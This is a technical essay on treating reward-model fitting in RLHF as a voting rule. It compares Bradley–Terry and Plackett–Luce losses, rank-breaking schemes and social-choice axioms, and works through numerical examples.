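# Plackett–Luce ranking losses as aggregation rules for reward learning

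## Reward learning seen as voting

Reward learning is the part of language-model training that turns people's judgements of a model's answers into a numerical score, the reward. Developers show people several answers to the same prompt, record which ones they prefer, and fit a second model, the reward model, so that its scores match those preferences. The fit can use a statistical model such as Bradley–Terry, for choices between two answers, or Plackett–Luce, for rankings of three or more. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. People often disagree about which answer is better, yet each answer ends up with a single reward. The procedure that combines their preferences into rewards is therefore a kind of voting rule, and it can be judged by the criteria that election theorists use, such as whether it respects a unanimous or majority preference.

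Below, an answer under comparison is a *response*, and anyone whose preferences enter the fit is a *voter*.

### From comparisons to a tuned model

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions. Next they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally they have the language model generate responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT. After a model has learned to predict text, developers now combine RLHF with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

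For example, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, one of its early systems, and had them rank four to nine responses to each prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). OpenAI then split each ranking into all the pairs it implies, 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine, and fitted the reward model to those pairs.

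The model for the pairs was Bradley–Terry. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that a voter prefers a to b is

P(a beats b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The exponential e^r is the response's *worth*, so each response wins in proportion to its worth. Only the gap between two rewards matters, and adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. To fit the rewards, developers choose those under which the observed choices are most probable, which amounts to minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of

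loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

This loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 when it is lower by 2. Ranking the two responses in the wrong order produces a high loss, but widening the gap between correctly ordered rewards still lowers the loss a little.

The last step uses the learned rewards to tune the language model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the idealised case where training reaches the optimum, the tuned model multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Here r is the response's reward, and β sets how strongly rewards affect the model. When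 β is large, even a small difference in reward shifts a lot of probability, so if the fit slightly favours one side of a disagreement, the finished model can favour it strongly.

### Noisy observers or different values

Suppose three voters out of five prefer a to b. One can treat their disagreement as measurement error. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that a judge perceives the true reward of each response plus a random error, and picks whichever response looks better. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the formula follows exactly. On this view, voters are interchangeable, and each gives a noisy measurement of the same true rewards. A 60–40 split gives an estimate of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, for the difference between the rewards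 of a and b, and more data will make that estimate more precise.

Annotators may also disagree because they want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its makers ask users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who needed the information. More data would not fix the problem, because the disagreement does not come from mistakes.

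The comparisons alone do not show whether voters disagree because of random error or differing values. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for both, and for anything else that affects a voter's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and their disagreements could come from carelessness, conviction or some of each. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as aligned to a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to human values at large.

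A voter can also be a principle. Some developers ask for judgements against written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each principle as a voter who ranks responses by that principle alone. Disagreement between such voters is not noise. Principles are also more likely than people to be unanimous, since three principles will often agree on a pair of responses, while hundreds of people rarely will.

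How to judge the fit depends on why the voters disagree. If they are noisy observers, the natural test is how fast the estimates approach the true rewards. If they hold different values, there are no true rewards to approach. For that case, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for the method of social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. The method is to write down properties that any fair rule should have, called axioms, and check whether the rule has them. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) made the general case for this approach in a position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. By 2026, Halpern and colleagues could survey a body of theorems on which voting rules the usual training methods amount to, where those rules fail, and what might replace them.

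### The axioms on one example

The rule takes a *profile*, the list of all voters' rankings, and assigns each response a reward. Sorting the responses by reward gives a collective ranking. For example, suppose five voters rank three replies to a medical question. Reply a is short and blunt, b is long and careful, and c is b with a spelling mistake. Three voters rank a > b > c. The other two value care most and rank b > c > a. The table shows how many voters prefer the response in each row to the one in each column, along with the Bradley–Terry rewards with a's reward set to zero.

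| | over a | over b | over c | Borda count | Bradley–Terry reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| b | 2 | – | 5 | 7 | 0.31 |
| c | 2 | 0 | – | 2 | −1.24 |

*Pareto optimality* (PO) requires that if every voter ranks one response above another, the first must get the higher reward. Here all five voters prefer b to c, so b must get a higher reward than c, but PO does not constrain the reward of a.

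The majority axioms are more demanding. A *Condorcet winner* is a response that beats every other response in a pairwise majority vote. Reply a is one in the example, since it beats both rivals by three votes to two. *Majority consistency* requires that a response ranked first by more than half the voters get the highest reward. Three of the five voters rank a first, so a must get the highest reward. *Pairwise majority consistency* (PMC) requires the rewards to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the reward model can express it. In the example that ranking is a > b > c. A response that most voters rank first is always a Condorcet winner, but a compromise response can be a Condorcet winner even if few or no voters rank it first.

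The *Borda count* is a voting rule that adds up each response's pairwise wins over all voters and ranks the responses by their totals. Here b wins, with seven wins to a's six. Although a beats b head to head, b makes up the difference against c, which no voter ranks above b.

The Bradley–Terry rewards in the last column come out in the same order. This must happen whenever every response has its own freely adjustable reward and every pair gets equally many comparisons. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which means that each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. For example, the fitted model predicts that 57.6% of voters prefer b to a and 82.4% prefer b to c. These shares add up to 1.40 wins per voter, which matches b's seven wins among five voters. Since predicted wins rise with the reward, the response with more wins must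 have the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and actual wins back to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the match with Borda for preference data with hidden context.

In this example, the standard fit respects unanimity but overrides the majority. With β at 10, the gap of 0.31 between b and a would multiply the tuned model's odds of b over a by about 21.

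Whether that outcome is bad depends on what one wants. Two of the five voters rank a last and none ranks b last, and the usual defence of Borda is that it finds responses most people can accept. The usual complaint is that it rewards blandness. Majority consistency may also be the wrong requirement for reward learning. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that a reward model has to score every response, and that picking a single winner is no longer the main objective. That is a fair point, but the tuning step moves probability towards whatever scores highest, so the top place still matters. Pareto optimality is less disputed, since every standard voting rule satisfies it and a rule that fails it ignores a unanimous preference.

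Developers can also change the voting rule without changing the loss. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before fitting. In the example, the labels are then a over b, a over c and b over c, and the fit ranks a first, which is a different winner from the same five people's votes. The result follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals a response defeats by majority.

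PMC applies only when some ranking agrees with every pairwise majority, so it imposes no requirement when the majorities form a cycle. Suppose three voters rank a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so every ranking contradicts at least one majority. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, call PMC vacuous in such cases. A cycle among only some of the responses removes the requirement for all of them. If all three voters place a fourth response, d, above the other three, d is the Condorcet winner and the unanimous favourite. A rule could still rank d last without violating PMC, because a, b and c form a cycle, but it would violate Pareto optimality.

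### Free and linear rewards

The match with Borda assumed *free rewards*, meaning that each response's reward could be adjusted without affecting any other. Free rewards isolate the voting part of the problem, but no working reward model uses them, because they give no score to a response that nobody has compared. Dai and Fleisig distinguish aggregating the opinions that people gave, which is all an election does, from generalising to responses they never saw.

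A reward model computes its score from features of the response so that it can generalise to new responses. With *linear rewards*, the score is a weighted sum of known features, and fitting adjusts only the weights. This partly matches practice, since Lambert describes how developers usually build a reward model by putting a small linear layer on top of a language model's internal representation of the text. But they often train the representation too, so the linear case is best treated as a simplification for theoretical analysis.

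The restriction limits which rankings are possible. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with three responses and one feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. The reward is the feature times a weight. A positive weight ranks the responses from highest feature value to lowest, and a negative weight reverses that order, so the other four of the six rankings are impossible. If b has the value 0, a has 1 and c has 2, no linear reward can produce the five voters' majority ranking a > b > c. PMC requires the majority ranking only when some linear reward can produce it, so here it again requires nothing.

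The Bradley–Terry fit respects unanimity when rewards are free, but can violate it when they are linear. Ge and colleagues proved that this failure can occur for a broad family of pairwise losses that includes Bradley–Terry. Any claim about whether a method satisfies Pareto optimality therefore has to specify the kind of reward.

### Pairs or rankings

InstructGPT's contractors ranked responses, and the team fitted the reward model to pairs taken from those rankings. Halpern and colleagues note that this conversion is common, and that most of the methods they survey need only the share of voters who prefer each response to each other one. These shares don't determine how often a response is ranked first, second or last. If one voter ranks a > b > c and another ranks c > b > a, every pair splits one to one. The same is true if the rankings are b > a > c and c > a > b, although the response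 both voters rank second is now a instead of b. A rule that uses only pairwise counts must treat these two sets of rankings alike.

The Plackett–Luce model works from the rankings themselves, treating each as a series of choices of the best remaining response, and it does assign different probabilities to these two profiles. The opinions are the same whether they are recorded as rankings or as pairs. Does the choice of likelihood change which response wins? And does fitting whole rankings protect a unanimous or majority preference that fitting pairs would override?

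## How a ranking enters the Plackett–Luce likelihood

The Plackett–Luce model assigns a probability to every possible ranking of a *slate*, the set of responses that one voter sees together. In the model, the voter picks the best response on the slate, sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and carries on until only one is left. At each step, or *stage*, a response wins with probability equal to its share of the total worth still on the slate. Writing w(a) for the worth e^r(a), the ranking a > b > c has probability

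P(a > b > c) = w(a) / (w(a) + w(b) + w(c)) × w(b) / (w(b) + w(c)).

The last response needs no factor, because the voter has no choice left to make. For a slate of K responses the formula has K − 1 factors, one for each slate size from K down to 2. Suppose a, b and c have worths 4, 2 and 1. The six possible rankings then have these probabilities:

| Ranking | First choice | Second choice | Probability |
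|---|---|---|---|
| a > b > c | 4/7 | 2/3 | 8/21 = 0.381 |
| a > c > b | 4/7 | 1/3 | 4/21 = 0.190 |
| b > a > c | 2/7 | 4/5 | 8/35 = 0.229 |
| b > c > a | 2/7 | 1/5 | 2/35 = 0.057 |
| c > a > b | 1/7 | 2/3 | 2/21 = 0.095 |
| c > b > a | 1/7 | 1/3 | 1/21 = 0.048 |

Plackett–Luce treats a ranking of three responses as one three-way choice followed by a two-way choice between the remaining two. If developers split the same ranking into pairs, they get three two-way choices. For InstructGPT's slates, Plackett–Luce would use 3 to 8 choices per ranking instead of 6 to 36 pairs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) use Plackett–Luce to model how a person ranks K responses for RLHF in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. With two responses, Plackett–Luce reduces to Bradley–Terry.

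### Two routes to the formula

One derivation starts from Luce's choice axiom, proposed by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959. It requires that the odds between two responses not depend on the other responses on the slate. In the example, a is twice as likely as b to win whether c is present (4/7 against 2/7) or absent (2/3 against 1/3).

The axiom alone determines the formula for a single choice. Let the worth of each response be its odds against an arbitrary reference response. These odds are the same on every slate, so the probability of choosing a response is its worth divided by the total worth of the slate. Rankings need a further assumption, which Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, state as a separate condition: the voter builds the ranking from the top down, through independent choices that each obey the axiom.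 The axiom is doubtful when two responses are nearly the same text, since they compete for the same supporters.

The other derivation replaces the sequence of choices with a single sort. As in the noisy-observer account of Bradley–Terry, the voter perceives each reward with Gumbel noise, then sorts the responses by perceived value. To see why this gives the same formula, we can convert each perceived value u into a time t = e^(−u), so that the response perceived as best has the shortest time. For a response of worth w, the probability that t exceeds s is e^(−ws), the same as for an alarm clock that is equally likely to ring at every moment, at rate w. The ranking is the order in which the clocks ring. The clock for response a rings first with probability equal to its share of the total rate. After it rings, the remaining waiting times for b and c have the same distributions as at the start,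 so b's clock rings next with probability w(b) / (w(b) + w(c)).

The economists Beggs, Cardell and Hausman came to the model by this route and used it in 1981 to estimate the demand for electric cars from people's rankings of hypothetical vehicles. As Albagli (2026) recounts in *Estimating Preferences from Coarse Rankings*, their derivation relies on the fact that, with this noise, the value a person places on the top item is independent of how that person orders the rest. Economists call the model the rank-ordered logit, and the manual for the statistics package Stata also lists "exploded logit" and "Plackett–Luce" as names for it.

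### The pairs inside a ranking

Whether a's clock rings before b's does not depend on c. The probability that a voter places a above b is therefore w(a) / (w(a) + w(b)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. In the table, a is above b in three of the six rankings, and their probabilities add up to 8/21 + 4/21 + 2/21 = 2/3, the same as 4 / (4 + 2).

Hunter (2004) proves in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* that if any responses are removed from the slate, the rankings of the others still follow Plackett–Luce with the same worths. Developers can therefore combine slates of different sizes in one fit.

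The converse does not hold, because voters can match Bradley–Terry on every pair without ranking by Plackett–Luce. Suppose a voter ranks from the bottom up, eliminating one response at each stage with probability inversely proportional to its worth. This voter prefers a to b with probability 2/3, as before, and the other two pairs also match. But the voter eliminates c first with probability 1 / (1/4 + 1/2 + 1) = 4/7, about 0.57, whereas under Plackett–Luce c comes last with probability 8/21 + 8/35, about 0.61. Nair, Astroza and colleagues (2017), in *An Application of a Rank Ordered Probit Modeling Approach*, trace this incompatibility to an impossibility theorem that Luce and Patrick Suppes published in 1965. The difference could matter for annotation, since discarding bad answers before comparing good ones is a natural way to rank a long slate.

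### Fitting rewards to rankings

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The loss for one ranking is

loss = −Σ [ r(chosen) − log Σ e^r(remaining) ],

where the outer sum runs over the K − 1 stages and the inner sum covers every response still on the slate at that stage, including the chosen one. With worths 4, 2 and 1, the loss is 0.97 for a > b > c and 3.04 for the reverse order. With equal rewards it is 1.79 for any ranking of three. In learning to rank, the field that trains search engines to order their results, the same loss goes by the name ListMLE, from work by Fen Xia and colleagues in 2008. There the items are documents and the slate is the list of results for a query.

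The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to one response's reward has a simple form:

gradient for a = (stages a won) − (stages a was expected to win).

The expected number of stages that response a wins is the sum of w(a) / (total worth of the responses still available) over the stages in which a was available. At the maximum of the likelihood, this equals the number of stages a actually won, for every response a. To find the maximum, Hunter's algorithm repeatedly replaces each response's worth with the number of stages it won, divided by the sum of 1 / (total worth of the responses still available) over the stages in which it was available. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged.

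In any one ranking, every response wins exactly one stage except the last-place response, which wins none. The number of stages a response wins across rankings therefore measures only how often it avoided last place. The rest of its position enters through the expected number of wins, which depends on the stages it faced. A first-place response faces one stage and wins it, while a second-to-last response loses several stages before winning one.

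Plackett–Luce differs from the Borda count here. Bradley–Terry matches Borda because its predicted wins depend only on the rewards. In a Plackett–Luce fit, as Han and Xu point out, the expected number of wins also depends on the observed rankings, which determine the stages each response faced, so the argument for Borda no longer applies.

The two small profiles from the end of the previous section make the difference concrete. When one voter ranks a > b > c and another ranks c > b > a, Bradley–Terry gives all three responses the same reward. For Plackett–Luce, set the worths of a and c to 1, since the profile treats them alike, and call b's worth x. Response b won two stages. It faced two three-way choices and two two-way choices, so the fit requires

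2x / (2 + x) + 2x / (1 + x) = 2,

which gives x = √2. Response b's reward is higher than the others' by log √2, about 0.35. With the other profile, b > a > c and c > a > b, response a gets the extra 0.35 instead. So the choice of likelihood can change which response wins, even though the model's own pairwise probabilities are Bradley–Terry.

Response b gains because the Plackett–Luce likelihood penalizes last place heavily. If all rewards start out equal, the gradient from one ranking of three responses is +2/3 for the top response, +1/6 for the middle one and −5/6 for the bottom one. Moving from second to first adds 1/2 to a response's gradient, while moving from last to second adds 1. Fitting the three pairs instead gives evenly spaced gradients of +1, 0 and −1. Under Plackett–Luce, the imbalance grows with the number of responses ranked. With nine responses, moving from last to eighth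 still adds 1, but moving from second to first adds only 1/8. These gradients change as the rewards move apart, but they show how the fit first moves the rewards.

In Hunter's analysis of the 2002 season of NASCAR, an American car-racing series, the two ways of scoring rank Tony Stewart and Rusty Wallace in opposite orders. Both entered all 36 races. Stewart had the better average place, 12.61 against 13.17, so counting the drivers each beat would put him ahead, but the Plackett–Luce fit gave Wallace the higher reward, 2.06 against 1.83.

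### Partial rankings

*Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of partial ranking that are easy to confuse. In a *subset ranking*, the annotator sees only some of the responses and ranks them all. In a *top-k ranking*, the annotator sees every response but orders only the best k. If an annotator saw only a and b and reported a > b, the probability of that ranking is w(a) / (w(a) + w(b)). If the annotator saw six responses and named a and b as the top two, in that order, the probability is a product of two factors, with all six worths in the first denominator and the five remaining worths in the second. Software often supports only one of the two formats, and if a developer enters top-k data as subset rankings, the fit loses the information that a and b both beat the other four responses.

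In best-of-K data, the voter names only a favourite, so k = 1 and the likelihood has a single factor. A voter may also mark the best two without ordering them. Albagli shows that the likelihood is then the sum of the probabilities of all orders consistent with the answer. For example, if a, b and c have worths 4, 2 and 1, a voter marks a and b as the best two with probability 8/21 + 8/35 = 64/105.

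The Bradley–Terry formula holds for a pair chosen without looking at the ranking, but it can fail when a partial ranking determines which pair is seen. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) gives an example with three items of worths 14, 5 and 1, where only the top two places of each ranking are visible. The two weaker items appear together only when the strongest comes last, which is rare. The item with worth 5 then beats the item with worth 1 just 56% of the time (19/34), although it would win 83% of direct comparisons. The top-k likelihood avoids this bias because it keeps the strongest item in its denominators.

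When voters disagree, the fitted order can depend heavily on how much of each ranking the developers collect. If they record only the first choices of the two earlier voters, with a > b > c and c > b > a, responses a and c get one vote each and b gets none, so b comes last. Fitting the same voters' full rankings puts b first.

### When a finite maximum exists

In that best-of-three data, b's reward has no finite estimate, because lowering it always makes the two observed choices more probable. Hunter gives the exact condition for avoiding this when voters give full rankings and each reward is a free parameter. For every split of the responses into two groups, each group must have a member that some voter ranked above a member of the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every response to every other. If one group always beats the other, raising all the winning group's rewards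 by the same amount keeps increasing the likelihood. When the condition holds, the maximum is unique up to adding a constant to every reward.

A unanimous preference on one pair does not violate the condition. The five voters in the previous section all preferred b to c, but two of them ranked c above a and three ranked a above b, so a chain of wins leads from c back to b. The condition fails when an item comes first, or last, in every ranking that includes it. In the NASCAR data, four of the 87 drivers finished last in every race they entered, and Hunter had to remove them before fitting. Turner and colleagues instead add an imaginary item of fixed worth to the data and give every real item half a win and half a loss against it. This keeps all estimates finite but pulls the worths towards equality.

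The condition is hard to meet in reward learning, where developers often have only one ranking per prompt. A single ranking can never meet it, because the last response has beaten nothing. Linear rewards help because the responses share weights, but the problem returns if some weights reproduce every observed ranking, since doubling those weights then raises the likelihood. Developers can keep the rewards finite by penalising large values or stopping the training early. The size of the gaps between rewards then depends partly on the penalty or the stopping point, not only on the voters.

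### Whether people rank this way

Both derivations assume equal noise at every stage, so a voter is as discriminating when choosing between the two worst responses as when choosing the best. Economists can test this directly by fitting the first choices alone, then the top two places, and so on, and checking whether the estimates shift systematically. Yan and Yoo (2014) explain in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* that if the model is correct, discarding the lower ranks makes the estimates less precise but does not cause such a shift.

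Estimates often change as lower ranks are added to the fit, a finding Yan and Yoo trace to a 1982 paper by Chapman and Staelin. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, then observed that the estimates often shrink steadily towards zero as each lower rank is added, which is what would happen if lower ranks were noisier. The common explanation is that ranking many items is tiring, and that people know what they like best but order the rest less carefully.

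Yan and Yoo show that the same shrinkage can arise with consistent voters. They take three alternatives with true utilities of 2.22, 1.11 and 0 and add noise from a uniform distribution with the same variance as the Gumbel. Each voter ranks the alternatives by utility plus noise, with equal care at every rank. With unlimited data, a fit to first choices gives the top two alternatives utilities of 2.21 and 1.27 relative to the third, while a fit to full rankings gives 1.85 and 0.88. The first-choice fit reproduces the true shares of first choices exactly, but the full-ranking fit predicts that the weakest alternative will come first 10.3% of the time, compared with a true share of 7.3%. Normally distributed noise produces similar shrinkage.

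Differences in voters' values can also shift the estimates. The two voters with opposite rankings made no errors, yet b went from last to first when the fit included their lower ranks. So a difference between the estimates from shallow and deep rankings is good evidence that Plackett–Luce does not describe the data, but it does not show that voters filled in the lower ranks carelessly.

Plackett–Luce handles careless choices at the bottom of a ranking badly, because when rewards are nearly equal it gives the most weight to the choice between the two worst responses. Developers could keep only the top few stages of each ranking and use the top-k likelihood, which discards some data. They could also fit a separate noise level for each stage. Yan and Yoo object that no distribution of noise in a single sort of the alternatives produces a model with stage-specific noise, so the model has to assume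 that people rank through a sequence of separate choices.

The economic studies mostly used surveys about consumer goods, transport, health and the environment. Ranking nine long answers is probably at least as tiring as completing those surveys, so the same pattern would not be surprising among annotators. The agreement rate among InstructGPT's contractors can't show whether it occurs, because it is a single overall figure that does not separate the top of the rankings from the bottom. Developers who keep their annotators' full rankings could run the economists' test on them.

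## Splitting a ranking into pairs

A developer who has collected rankings can fit Plackett–Luce to them directly or use *rank-breaking*, which replaces each ranking with pairwise comparisons that it implies and fits Bradley–Terry to those. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes both approaches. The result of rank-breaking depends on which pairs the developer keeps and how much weight each pair gets.

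Suppose a voter ranks a > b > c > d. In 2013 Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, classified breakings by the positions they compare:

| Breaking | Pairs kept from a > b > c > d |
|---|---|
| Full | a > b, a > c, a > d, b > c, b > d, c > d |
| Top-2 | a > b, a > c, a > d, b > c, b > d |
| Position-2 | b > c, b > d |
| Adjacent | a > b, b > c, c > d |

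Position-k breaking compares the response in place k with every response below it, so it covers the same decision as stage k of Plackett–Luce. In the ranking a, b, c, d, the second stage of Plackett–Luce models one choice of b from b, c and d, while position-2 breaking uses two separate comparisons, b over c and b over d. Top-k breaking combines positions 1 to k, and full breaking combines all positions.

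Ouyang and colleagues used full breaking for InstructGPT. They first tried shuffling all the pairs into one dataset, but the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each response in a slate of nine appears in eight pairs. They therefore processed all the pairs from a slate together, which also let the model score each response only once. They divided the total loss for a slate of K responses by its number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2. Each pair counts for 1/6 in a slate of four and 1/36 in a slate of nine, so every ranking has the same total weight. Without this division, as Lambert points out, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss.

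### Why the product of pairs is not a ranking model

Under full breaking, the likelihood of a ranking is the product of the probabilities of its pairs. If a, b and c have worths of 4, 2 and 1, the ranking a > b > c splits into a > b, a > c and b > c, with probabilities 2/3, 4/5 and 2/3. Their product is 16/45. The table compares these products with the Plackett–Luce probabilities from the previous section.

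| Ranking | Plackett–Luce | Product of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| a > b > c | 0.381 | 0.356 |
| a > c > b | 0.190 | 0.178 |
| b > a > c | 0.229 | 0.178 |
| b > c > a | 0.057 | 0.044 |
| c > a > b | 0.095 | 0.044 |
| c > b > a | 0.048 | 0.022 |
| Total | 1 | 0.82 |

The products add up to less than 1 because multiplying the probabilities treats the comparisons as independent, as if three different people had made them. Independent comparisons can form a cycle, which doesn't correspond to any ranking. For example, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5 = 4/45. The opposite cycle has the same probability, and together they account for the missing 0.18.

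Statisticians call such a product a composite likelihood. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, use the idea to analyse rank-breaking. Each factor is the correct probability for its pair, and the only error is treating the pairs as independent. With enough data, that error does not affect the estimates, because the average loss is a sum over pairs, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the parts depend on one another. If voters rank a, b and c by Plackett–Luce with worths 4, 2 and 1, two thirds of them place a above b. The loss for that pair is lowest when the fitted probability is also two thirds, and the true worths minimise the loss for every pair at once.

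Han and Xu call the product a quasi-likelihood and prove that its estimates converge to the true rewards even when slates differ in size and some responses appear more often than others. But treating the comparisons as independent overstates the evidence. One person's ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, and a margin of error computed as if 36 people had answered would be too narrow.

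### Which breakings recover the true worths

A breaking is *consistent* for Plackett–Luce if the fitted worths approach the true ones as the number of rankings drawn from that model grows. Azari Soufiani and colleagues give a test for this. For every pair a and b, the odds of a beating b must equal w(a) / w(b) among the rankings from which the breaking extracts a comparison of the two.

To apply the test, imagine 105 voters whose rankings match the Plackett–Luce probabilities exactly. Then 40 rank a > b > c, 20 rank a > c > b, 24 rank b > a > c, 6 rank b > c > a, 10 rank c > a > b and 5 rank c > b > a. The next table shows how many comparisons each side wins, with the odds in brackets. The last column shows the results if a developer keeps only the best and worst response from each ranking.

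| Pair | Full | Adjacent | Best against worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 70–35 (2.00) | 50–29 (1.72) | 20–6 (3.33) |
| b against c | 70–35 (2.00) | 46–25 (1.84) | 24–10 (2.40) |
| a against c | 84–21 (4.00) | 44–16 (2.75) | 40–5 (8.00) |

Only full breaking gives the correct odds. Adjacent breaking compares a with c only when b is not between them, so it drops 40 of a's wins over c (the voters who rank a > b > c) but only 5 of c's wins over a (those who rank c > b > a). Fitting Bradley–Terry to the adjacent pairs gives worths of about 2.92, 1.76 and 1, which are in the right order but too close together. Keeping only the best and worst exaggerates the gaps. For three responses, full breaking is the sum of the other two columns, and their errors cancel.

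Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that adjacent breaking is consistent only in the trivial case where all the worths are equal. Position-k breaking, which compares the item in place k with each item ranked below it, is always consistent. Both items in such a pair were still on the slate at stage k, and by Luce's choice axiom the odds between them do not depend on what else was there. Combining several positions preserves these odds, so top-k and full breaking are also consistent.

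Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, proved that a breaking is consistent for Plackett–Luce if and only if it is a union of position-k breakings. For consistency, then, a developer who compares the response in a given place with one lower-ranked response must compare it with all of them. They estimated the worths by the method of moments, which matches observed averages to predicted ones, instead of by maximum likelihood. Zhao and Xia proved the same condition for the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

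The condition for consistency depends on the kind of noise in the voters' rankings. For the voters described in the previous section, who rank from the bottom up by eliminating one response at a time, the 2014 paper shows that a consistent breaking must compare the response in each chosen place with every response above it. For normally distributed noise, only full breaking is consistent. Full breaking is therefore the only choice that works for all three kinds of voter, although normal noise also requires a different formula for the pair probabilities.

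Full breaking can recover the true worths when the Plackett–Luce fit cannot. For bottom-up voters with worths 4, 2 and 1, pairwise choices follow Bradley–Terry, so fitting Bradley–Terry to all their pairs recovers those worths. Fitting Plackett–Luce to their whole rankings gives about 3.67, 1.85 and 1. This error is small, but it does not shrink with more data.

### Weights for partial rankings

Full breaking loses its guarantee when voters give incomplete rankings. Suppose the 105 voters name only the worst of the three responses. Then 64 name c, 30 name b and 11 name a. Each answer implies that the other two responses beat the one named, so a beats c 64 times and loses 11 times. These counts give odds of 5.8 to 1, but the true odds are 4 to 1. This is the same bias as in the previous section's top-two data.

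Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, repair this by keeping only the wins of *separators*, responses for which the answer shows exactly which others rank above and which below, with at least one below. Suppose an annotator names a as the best of six responses, e as the fifth and f as the worst, and leaves b, c and d unordered in between. Full breaking extracts 12 comparisons. The separators are a and e, so the method keeps a's five wins and e's win over f. It drops the six wins of b, c and d over e and f, because the answer implies those wins but does not show at which stage b, c or d won.

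Comparisons from the same separator must have equal weight, or the fit becomes inconsistent, but the weights may differ between separators. Khetan and Oh weight each comparison from a separator in place p by 1/(K − p), so that the weights for each separator sum to 1. In the example, each of a's five wins counts for 1/5 and e's single win counts for 1. Plackett–Luce similarly treats each stage as one choice, however many responses remain. Khetan and Oh's formula is meant to improve accuracy, since any positive weights for the separators would give the right answer with unlimited data.

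In simulations, each ranking contained 128 items drawn from a pool of 1,024 and had eight separators. The error of the weighted fit kept falling with more rankings, while the error of a uniformly weighted fit to an equal number of randomly chosen pairs levelled off. With few rankings, however, this uniform fit, though inconsistent, can be more accurate because its estimates vary less, so consistency alone may be a poor guide for a small dataset.

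The method also assumes that developers decide in advance which places to ask about. If annotators choose which responses to leave unordered, perhaps because those responses seem close, the choice carries information about the rewards and the guarantee no longer applies. When an answer has no separators, for example when annotators name only the worst response, no consistent breaking exists. Developers can still use the exact likelihood from the previous section, but its sum over complete rankings can have many terms. If an annotator reveals only which response came ninth and which eight came above it, those eight can be ordered in 40,320 ways.

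### Agreement when the model is true

If voters rank by Plackett–Luce, fitting whole rankings and fitting all their pairs converge to the same rewards as the data grows. The usual voting rules also order the responses by worth. A response with higher worth beats one with lower worth in more than half of the rankings, so the majority preferences follow the order of the worths and cannot form a cycle. The higher-worth response is also more likely to beat any third response, so it has the higher Borda count. With worths 4, 2 and 1, responses a, b and c average 1.47, 1.00 and 0.53 pairwise wins per voter. They come first in 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of the rankings, so counting only first choices gives the same order.

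In this situation a developer cannot use the voting axioms to choose between the fits, which leaves practical considerations such as how much data and computing each fit needs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) reports that Lee, Yi and Oh found theoretical advantages for Plackett–Luce but faster computation and better empirical results for a rank-breaking fit.

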